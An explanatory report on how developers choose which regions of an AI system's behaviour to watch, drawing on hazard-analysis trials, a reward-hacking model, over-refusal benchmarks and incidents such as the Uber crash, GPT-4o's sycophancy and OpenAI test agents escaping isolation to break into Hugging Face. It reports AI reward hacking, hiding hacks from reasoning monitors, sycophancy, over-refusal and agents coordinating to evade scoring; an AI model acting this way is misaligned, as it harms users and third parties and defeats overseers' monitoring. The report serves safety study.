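|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How the whole service works, including the people around it | Once there is a rough design | Staff time, often tens of hours for a small system | A list from STPA, a ranking from FMEA |
| Threat modelling | Who might attack and what they can already do | Once there is a rough design | Specialists' time, and revisions as attackers adapt | A list with the hardest tasks marked |
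| Capability thresholds | Which abilities could enable severe harm and how to test for them | Thresholds at any time, tests once a model exists | Expert testing of each major model | A yes or no for each subject |
| Red-team prioritisation | What counts as a failure | Once a version runs | Testers' time, repeated after each major change | A ranking of weaknesses, which may ignore severity |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that not every method of risk analysis will suit every developer. A chain that buys its model from an AI company would do well to leave most capability testing to that company and spend its time on the other three methods.

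An analysis can go unfinished even when it requires only modest effort. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial of FMEA in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed eight analyses, and seven of the others failed because the participants had no time.

FMEA's ranking is also less reliable than it looks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that its scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Ties like the one described earlier are common because the three ten-point scales can produce only 120 different products. People also disagree about the scores. In a British radiotherapy centre's analysis, individual scores for half of the 34 failure modes varied by more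 than five points on at least one scale (*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*). The staff settled the final scores by discussion.

Red-team success rates have a similar problem, because a high rate shows that an attack works but not how many people will try it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes treating such rates as estimates tied to a probabilistic threat model. The chain would have to specify what kinds of forged prescription it expects, and how often, before it could infer much about risk from a 10% success rate.

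### What the comparative trials found

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system). The pairings differed between groups, so each method was used once on every system. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to write down what the software must do to be safe.

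| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of the types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The percentages in the first column, which the researchers call "recall", are shares of everything the students reported, so they add up to 100%. They don't show what proportion of the real dangers each method found, and a method that prompted students to write down more trivial requirements would score higher. Each average also comes from only three group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. Fault trees were at a disadvantage because they start from an accident that somebody has already named.

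Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, yet they judge STPA less efficient because it took longest. Their trial is reasonable evidence that STPA leads beginners to write down more, and more varied, requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a case study on aircraft wheel brakes in which STPA found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had missed, particularly those involving software and people. Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study.

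Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried FMEA and STPA on an AI system, a tool that turns text into images for artists. They ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. One researcher then led both analyses at three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of each stage:

| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe actions listed with STPA |
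|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the tool | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47. The totals mean little because the researchers weren't trying to make complete lists, but the contents differed. Both analyses showed that a filter that removes foreign words might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. STPA also showed that the staff responsible for safety might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. FMEA took the researcher through the data processing steps, while STPA required a diagram of who instructs whom. Since the same person led both analyses, some of the agreement may come from the researcher rather than the methods.

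*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by much of the same team, collected first impressions of the two methods from 30 practitioners at six companies. The practitioners liked the methods' structure but noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. One expected STPA to need more coordination between teams. They also doubted that either method would work well for a general-purpose model with no defined use. These impressions help predict adoption, but they don't show which method finds more dangers.

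### A trial of all four

All these trials compare one kind of hazard analysis with another. No published study appears to compare hazard analysis, threat modelling, capability thresholds and red-team prioritisation on the same system.

A good comparison of the four methods could use an assistant that has already run for a year. The researchers would give 30 teams the design as it stood before launch and a working copy for testing, but withhold the year's incidents. Six teams would use each method, and the other six would simply discuss what might go wrong, so that the researchers could tell whether the methods beat ordinary discussion. Every team would get the same number of hours, and each would then divide 2,000 reviews among the regions it had chosen. Without a fixed number of reviews, a team could win by flagging everything.

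Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would count the serious incidents its reviews would probably have caught. Incident records include only what somebody noticed, so the researchers should also plant some faults. They could also combine the teams' lists in pairs, with the same total budget for each pair. If two teams using different methods caught no more than two teams using the same one, any benefit of pairing would be coming from the extra people.

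### Do the methods miss the same things?

The closest evidence comes from *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), which studied a service in London clinics where pharmacists manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Two teams of five, matched by profession, analysed the service on the same day. One used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks in six hours, including lunch. The other used a quicker method based on "what if" questions and listed 61 in two hours. Even counting partial matches, fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. From the overlap, the researchers estimated that about 190 risks might exist, so some 80 would have been on neither list.

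That seems a strong argument for using both methods, but both lists largely left out communication with other health services, such as family doctors, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a key problem. Both teams had worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled, so using a second method couldn't fill that gap. The estimate of 190 is also probably too low if the diagram caused both teams to miss some of the same risks, since the calculation assumes that they found risks independently.

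Shebl and colleagues found that two FMEA teams at different hospitals in the same English health trust both failed to list omitted doses when they studied the use of two antibiotics. Omitted doses were the most common failure in the trust's reports, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents over three years. Potts and colleagues note that the two teams had few risks in common, so lists can differ a great deal and still miss the same serious risk.

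Hospital staff presumably knew that doses sometimes get missed. STPA and the HAZOP guide word "no" would both have required them to consider a missed dose. A second method can therefore help the same experts when they know about a danger but haven't been asked about it. It helps much less when none of them knows the relevant fact.

Suppose each of the four methods misses half of the pharmacy's dangerous regions. If the misses were independent, together they would miss only about 6% (0.5⁴). Now suppose that 30% of the regions depend on facts that nobody in the room knows. Each method could still miss half overall, but together they would miss just over 30%, and a fifth method would hardly reduce that.

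Feeding one method's results into another can also pass on the first method's gaps. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) says that AI red teams often fail to model realistic attackers, and advises them to write an explicit threat model and follow it closely. This should make their attacks more realistic, but a red team that tests only what is in the threat model can't discover what its writers left out. The pharmacy could let some of its testers work without seeing the threat model.

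Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest making an STPA less dependent on one analyst by using several, perhaps chosen for their differences, and comparing their lists. The pharmacy could invite a hospital nurse, a fraud investigator and a customer who orders for an elderly parent. Each should write a list and sketch how medicines reach the patient before seeing anyone else's work. The nurse's sketch would probably include the letter that tells the pharmacy about a changed dose and takes two weeks to arrive.

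## How does a wrong choice of regions cause harm?

If nobody invites the nurse, delayed dose changes may never reach the chain's list, and patients will receive wrong doses that nobody is looking for. A bad list can also cause harm indirectly. Attackers avoid the regions that staff watch, training improves whatever the developer measures, and managers relax when the reports look good.

### Four kinds of error

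If the chain leaves children's doses off its list, only random reviews can find the ten dangerous answers about them each month, and staff can expect to wait about four years to see one.

If a region is on the list but its border is in the wrong place, staff find some of the failures and may believe they are seeing them all. For example, a flag triggered by words such as "my daughter" misses parents who never mention a child. A border can also be too wide, which makes dangerous conversations hard to find among harmless ones.

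A wrong weight usually does less damage than leaving a region out. In the earlier example, children's doses still got about 105 reviews with a severity score ten times too low. That gives staff about a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the ten dangerous answers in the first month, and they can then raise the weight. A weight of zero, however, amounts to leaving the region out.

A list that was right at launch can also be wrong a year later. Suppose care homes start using the assistant, and one employee orders for 40 residents from a single device. The chain listed "one device asks about the records of several unrelated customers" to catch thieves, but that region now contains mostly care workers. It is now easy to confuse two residents, and nothing on the list covers that mistake. A new model can also make a list outdated, even if the customers stay the same. Three hundred clean reviews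 are evidence of a low failure rate for the model that gave those answers, but they are weak evidence about its replacement.

### Attackers move to weaker regions

Honest mistakes don't move when the chain reassigns its reviewers, but thieves do. Suppose a thief can either order sedatives to a new address, which does 10 units of harm, or order an early refill, which does 6. The chain stops 50% of the first fraud and 20% of the second. If the thief gains as much as the chain loses, the expected gain is harm × (1 − detection rate):

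- New address: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- Early refill: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8

The thief chooses the new address. The chain responds by raising detection there by 40 percentage points, to 90%, which cuts the expected gain from that fraud to 1. The thief then switches to early refills, which still have an expected gain of 4.8. A dashboard for new-address orders would show this type of fraud disappearing, but the thief's best expected gain has fallen by only 4%.

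If detection takes the same resources in both regions, the chain should have divided the 40 points so that both frauds had the same expected gain. Giving about 16 points to new addresses and 24 to early refills would lower each expected gain to about 3.4.

Even this division depends on a complete list of frauds. Suppose the thief can also upload a forged prescription, a fraud worth 4 that nobody has listed and the chain never detects. The thief can then expect at least 4 whatever the chain does about the other two frauds, so reducing the expected gain from those frauds below 4 gives no further protection against this thief.

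The example assumes that the thief knows the detection rates, can switch methods freely and loses nothing when an attempt fails. A thief who has to learn the rates by trial and error will switch more slowly, which gives staff time to notice. If the punishment is severe enough, some thieves will give up instead of switching.

### Training favours what the developer measures

Failures can also shift without an attacker. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model mathematically how this happens during training. Nayebi called reward hacking inevitable because of a limit on sampling. Wang and Huang instead adapt a 1991 economics result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

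The model rests on five assumptions:

1. The quality of an answer has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. Training works, so the AI responds to what the evaluation rewards.
4. The AI has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Each pair of tools that interact adds a new dimension, such as whether the AI uses one tool's output correctly in the other.

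Each quality improves with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The AI behaves as if it gave each quality one of these weights:

- Measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the developer cares about the quality, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the AI's behaviour.

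According to Proposition 1, which needs only the first four assumptions, unmeasured qualities get less effort than would be best for the developer, so the same effort could have produced a better overall result. The reward adds weight to every measured quality and none to the others. Suppose an unmeasured quality got its ideal share of effort. Every measured quality would then get more than its ideal share, because its weight has either grown or shrunk less than the unmeasured quality's. The total would exceed the available effort, which is impossible.

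For example, the chain might care equally about clear wording and about checking who will take a medicine, but reward only clear wording. Suppose w and r are 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50:50, but the assistant spends 80% on wording and 20% on checking, so the overall result is 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, checking gets 1% of the effort and the shortfall is 23%.

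The proposition compares two ways of dividing the same effort, so it doesn't imply that unmeasured qualities will get worse over time. With four times the effort, this assistant would still split it 80:20 but would do both things twice as well.

### Does adding tools make it worse?

Proposition 2 concerns agents with many tools. An agent with 3 tools has 3 possible pairs of tools, and an agent with 20 has 190. This part of the proof correctly shows that the share of qualities the developer measures falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

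Wang and Huang then conclude that hacking grows "without bound". They cite Proposition 1, but it shows only that some distortion exists, not that distortion grows as coverage falls. The table below extends the example to more tools, with λ at 0.5, one measured quality per tool, and every pair of tools interacting. In the first loss column, the reward for each measured quality stays at 1. In the second, the average reward across all qualities stays at 1, so the reward for each measured quality rises as coverage falls.

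| Tools | Qualities | Share measured | Loss with the same reward per measured quality | Loss with rewards concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 15 | 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10 | 55 | 18% | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 210 | 10% | 3% | 46% |

In the first case, the loss eventually falls because a reward that covers few qualities can't divert much effort, but in the second it keeps rising. More tools may well make reward hacking worse, depending on how strongly the evaluation rewards the few things it measures.

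Wang and Huang present two further claims only as conjectures. The first is that, beyond some level of ability, an AI will spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that a more capable AI could then leave its developer worse off. Both also assume that evaluations capture less as the AI becomes more capable, and the proof of the first is incomplete. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same AI more tools and measuring qualities that its evaluation ignores.

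Recent evidence suggests that developers can reduce reward hacking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is compatible with Proposition 1, which allows the distortion to shrink as λ falls.

The model also describes qualities of an answer, not regions of input space. The argument about a fixed budget applies only loosely to regions, because effort that the assistant spends on one conversation doesn't leave it with less for the next. The argument applies better to the chain's engineers, whose hours are limited. If managers judge them by failures in the listed regions, the engineers will have little reason to work on anything else.

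### Training away the warning sign

A developer can also train a model to hide a failure instead of avoiding it. Google found an example in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

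If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was hacking more. These figures come from one small run, and the signs of hacking are indirect.

Google's result is about watching a signal, the model's written reasoning, rather than a region of inputs. The pharmacy could cause a similar problem by penalising its assistant whenever it wrote that it was unsure of a patient's age. The assistant might stop mentioning its doubts and keep guessing.

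### False confidence

Suppose an assistant gives ten dangerous answers a month about children's doses and another ten because of mix-ups between care-home residents, but only children's doses are on the list. The developers reduce those from ten to one. The monthly report shows a 90% improvement, but the total has fallen by only 45%, from 20 to 11. The assistant is safer, but if managers take the report as proof of safety and double the number of customers, the total rises to 22, more than before the fix.

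Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the properties they are meant to measure remain uncertain. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the leading models scored too close together to be reliably told apart. A slightly higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of a better model, though the benchmark can still be valid.

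A detector's good score may also hold only for data like its training examples. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) tested detectors for content that is harmful because of how its words and pictures combine. One detector had an F1 score of 80.8 out of 100 on data like its training examples, but 47.3 and 49.8 on two other collections. Random guessing would score about 50 if harmful and harmless examples were equally common. A developer who had seen only the first score could easily have used this detector to set the boundary of a safety-critical region.

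### The cost of guarding too much

A developer who worries about missing something can widen the regions and make the model refuse more often, but refusals can do harm too. If the assistant refused every question about children's doses, it would avoid ten dangerous answers a month and leave 500 parents without help. If more than 2% of those parents guessed a dangerous dose, the refusals would cause more dangerous doses than they prevented.

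*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training can encourage models to rely on such surface features. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) identifies the stock refusal phrases in safety training data as a significant cause of over-refusal.

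*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured over-refusal in biology using 47 protein-design tasks, each with a benign, a borderline and a "dual-use" version. The benign versions concerned ordinary human proteins, and the dual-use versions concerned toxins or proteins from especially dangerous organisms. In May 2026, 18 models together refused the benign versions in 20.0% of trials, but the rate varied widely by model. Six refused at least 32% of the time, and the other 12 refused 6% or less.

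| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled. Refusals of dual-use requests couldn't rise because they were already at 100%. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues think is consistent with a filter that applies a few standard rules. If so, the increase may have come from a new filter around the model rather than the model itself. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

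Grok's results show that a model can refuse most dual-use requests without refusing many benign ones. But the dual-use versions also described legitimate research, so refusing all of them may not be ideal. A separate set of 15 requests had no legitimate purpose. Grok and all the Claude models refused all of these, while Mistral Large 3 refused 1.3% of the time.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones, even when the training includes nothing harmful. The chain should therefore repeat its tests on dangerous requests whenever it makes the assistant less likely to refuse.

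### When safety carries over to other regions

That loosening spread beyond the requests used in training, and caution can spread in the same way. If caution spreads far enough, leaving a region off the list matters less. This is the best reason to doubt that a wrong choice of regions always leads to serious harm. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality may also improve related ones, which would reduce the distortion. Their equations omit this effect because they assume each quality depends only on the effort spent on it.

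*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) provides some of the most encouraging evidence. The researchers trained agents to act more safely using 55 tasks with computer files, then tested them with eight other kinds of tools, including databases and shopping sites. Before the training, attacks succeeded 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Afterwards, they succeeded at most 13.3% of the time with any of the eight kinds of tools.

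Other studies find that caution in conversation often doesn't carry over to actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on matching requests, presented both as ordinary chat and with tools to use. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The healthcare tools could retrieve a patient's record and draft a medication plan. The tools alone may not explain the whole difference, because the wording also changed to explicitly invite the model to use them. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), all six models tested sometimes refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action.

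An experiment in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the results differ. Some models can answer a question about a picture in words or by marking a point or box on the picture, and a robot could then act on that mark. The researchers trained one such model to refuse requests involving direct harm and social bias, then tested it on physical danger around robots, which the training had not covered. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests from a separate benchmark.

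| Form of the training refusals | Harmful requests to mark the picture refused | Harmful requests for words refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Marks only | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Training the model to be cautious about one subject made it more cautious about others. Caution also carried over from marks to words, but not from words to marks. The model became more cautious about harmless requests too, most of all when the training covered only marks. The effect across subjects was uneven. After both forms of training, the model refused 97.2% of requests to mark something that would endanger a person, but only 64.0% when property was at risk.

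Training a model to be cautious in words sometimes makes it cautious with tools too. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers. Three became more cautious about harmful tool use and kept the harmless uses tested. Two others stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers ran each test only once, so a repeat might turn out differently.

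Teaching the pharmacy's assistant to be careful about children's doses might also improve its answers about doses in pregnancy, even though nobody had listed those as safety-critical. The pharmacy chain has much less reason to expect the same care when the assistant places an order, so it should test orders separately even if every written answer looks safe.

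## Which failures fell outside the watched regions?

The pharmacy chain could have sedatives on its list and still miss dangerous orders if it checks what its assistant writes about sedatives but not the orders it places. OpenAI had a similar gap in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Cybersecurity was one of the three subjects OpenAI tracked, but its monitors weren't running on that test. In other cases, the dangerous region wasn't on any list.

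### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The conditions were ordinary. The road was dry and lit, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was on its second loop of an established test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

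The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. It used an object's class to predict where the object would go. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software could assign pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions for prediction, so it couldn't infer from Herzberg's movement that she was crossing. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

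The region was therefore missing from the software's design. Uber did have a general safeguard, an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to catch whatever the software missed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the operator was looking at a phone and that this inattention was the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations.

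Uber could have learned before the accident, from federal road safety figures, that people cross roads away from crosswalks. At the time, about seven in ten pedestrian deaths in the United States happened away from intersections. Uber's self-driving cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, but in most of these another vehicle hit the Uber car. In the two where the Uber car hit something, it struck a bent post and a parked car. A team that built its list of safety-critical situations from those incidents would probably not have put pedestrians at the top.

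Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller also warned Uber executives by email that the test cars were routinely in accidents, as The Information reported later that year. His complaint was about the general standard of testing, so it wouldn't have led anyone to look at crosswalks, but it was a good reason to slow down.

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash. It later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when reclassifying it, put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That result comes from replaying a known accident, so it shows that Uber closed this gap but is little evidence that it closed any others. Streetsblog (2019) reported that prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty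 to endangerment in 2023.

### A release test for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One widely shared conversation showed it praising somebody for coming off their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

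OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, but mainly to track progress over time.

The tests that OpenAI did run were poorly suited to finding this fault. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The results suggested that people liked the model, as one would expect if it flattered them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

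Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy in language models since at least 2022, and OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk for a while. Some of its expert testers also said the new model felt slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the reason. OpenAI released the model anyway because its metrics were good, and has since called that the wrong decision.

It is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have sided with its testers, because OpenAI didn't say in its account how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates. The custom version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already received five major updates, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. The testers' unease was a weak signal if they had felt the same about most of those, but a strong one, which OpenAI ignored, if they had rarely complained.

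Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said behavioural problems, including problems with personality and reliability, could now block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and that it would give more weight to testers' judgement.

### Emotional reliance and mental-health crises

According to the same account, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but hadn't made that work part of its release process. Five weeks before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published studies on this, including a four-week trial with about 1,000 participants. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial couldn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, but the link was still a reason to start testing.

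OpenAI did so in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it announced that its standard safety tests for new models would cover emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. Suicide and self-harm were already part of those tests. It also published estimates of how common these conversations were:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
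|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

At the time, 0.15% of the roughly 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people a week. But a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain, on average, one about suicide and less than one showing emotional attachment, so random review can find almost no examples from a region that involves more than a million people.

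OpenAI also scored two versions of its GPT-5 model on difficult conversations about each subject. The figures below are the share of answers that met OpenAI's own standards.

| Subject | Already in standard tests? | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | No | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |

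Scores for the two subjects that OpenAI had not routinely tested started much lower. This fits the idea that developers improve what they measure, but the comparison is rough because each subject had its own set of conversations, chosen by OpenAI for their difficulty, and software did the scoring. The October version's scores also cover the problems that OpenAI had just been working on.

A subject could be on the list and still be only partly covered. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when somebody first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. A test of short conversations would miss that later answer.

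OpenAI published that admission on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide in April. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

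These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings. A developer that counted referrals to crisis lines as successes would have recorded more than 100 in these conversations. If the parents' account is right, the same conversations also contained the failures.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents taking the test were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

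OpenAI asked Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

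The subject could hardly have been more prominent on OpenAI's list, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, already had a High rating in it. But the threshold for that rating mainly concerned what people might do with a released model. OpenAI's strongest protections were accordingly around its public products, along with some of its internal work:

| Setting | Were OpenAI's monitors reading the models' written reasoning? |
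|---|---|
| Training of its most advanced models | On many runs |
| Internal use of coding agents | On a large majority of it |
| The ExploitGym tests | No |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity work so that it could measure its models' full ability. That is a sound reason to remove a safeguard that refuses requests, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor, which can alert staff without reducing a model's score. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the company had underestimated the model.

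OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring methods before making this estimate. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received several. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

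| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | The significance never reached the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
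| 4–5 July | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and some had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

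People at OpenAI therefore knew about the message board, but different people had seen different parts of the problem, much as the nurse in the pharmacy example knows about the delayed letters and the pharmacist doesn't. A better list of regions might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders were already looking at the right test.

OpenAI might have been able to identify one region in advance from its own results. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the test's builders had suspected that some were impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A developer could have tagged these tasks with a simple database query and more closely monitored the agents working on them. Before July, though, most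 people would have seen a task that no model could solve as a useful measure of progress, not as a danger.

Investigators also disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to obtain. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they could already produce the answers and feared that the scorer would detect cheating. OpenAI's August account includes both motives. A monitor designed only to spot stolen answers might have missed much of what the agents did.

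The independent reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their review and could remove non-public information. That scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), so the evidence about which settings OpenAI monitored, and what its monitors would have caught, comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

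In addition to the wider monitoring described earlier, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, so such tasks are now on a list of safety-critical regions.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, though it accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. There is some evidence that the incident was not a one-off, as The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour by agents across the major AI companies. Those may have been far less serious, and OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else this severe in its own review.

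Courts may have to consider how foreseeable the attack was. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim.

### A false tip to the police

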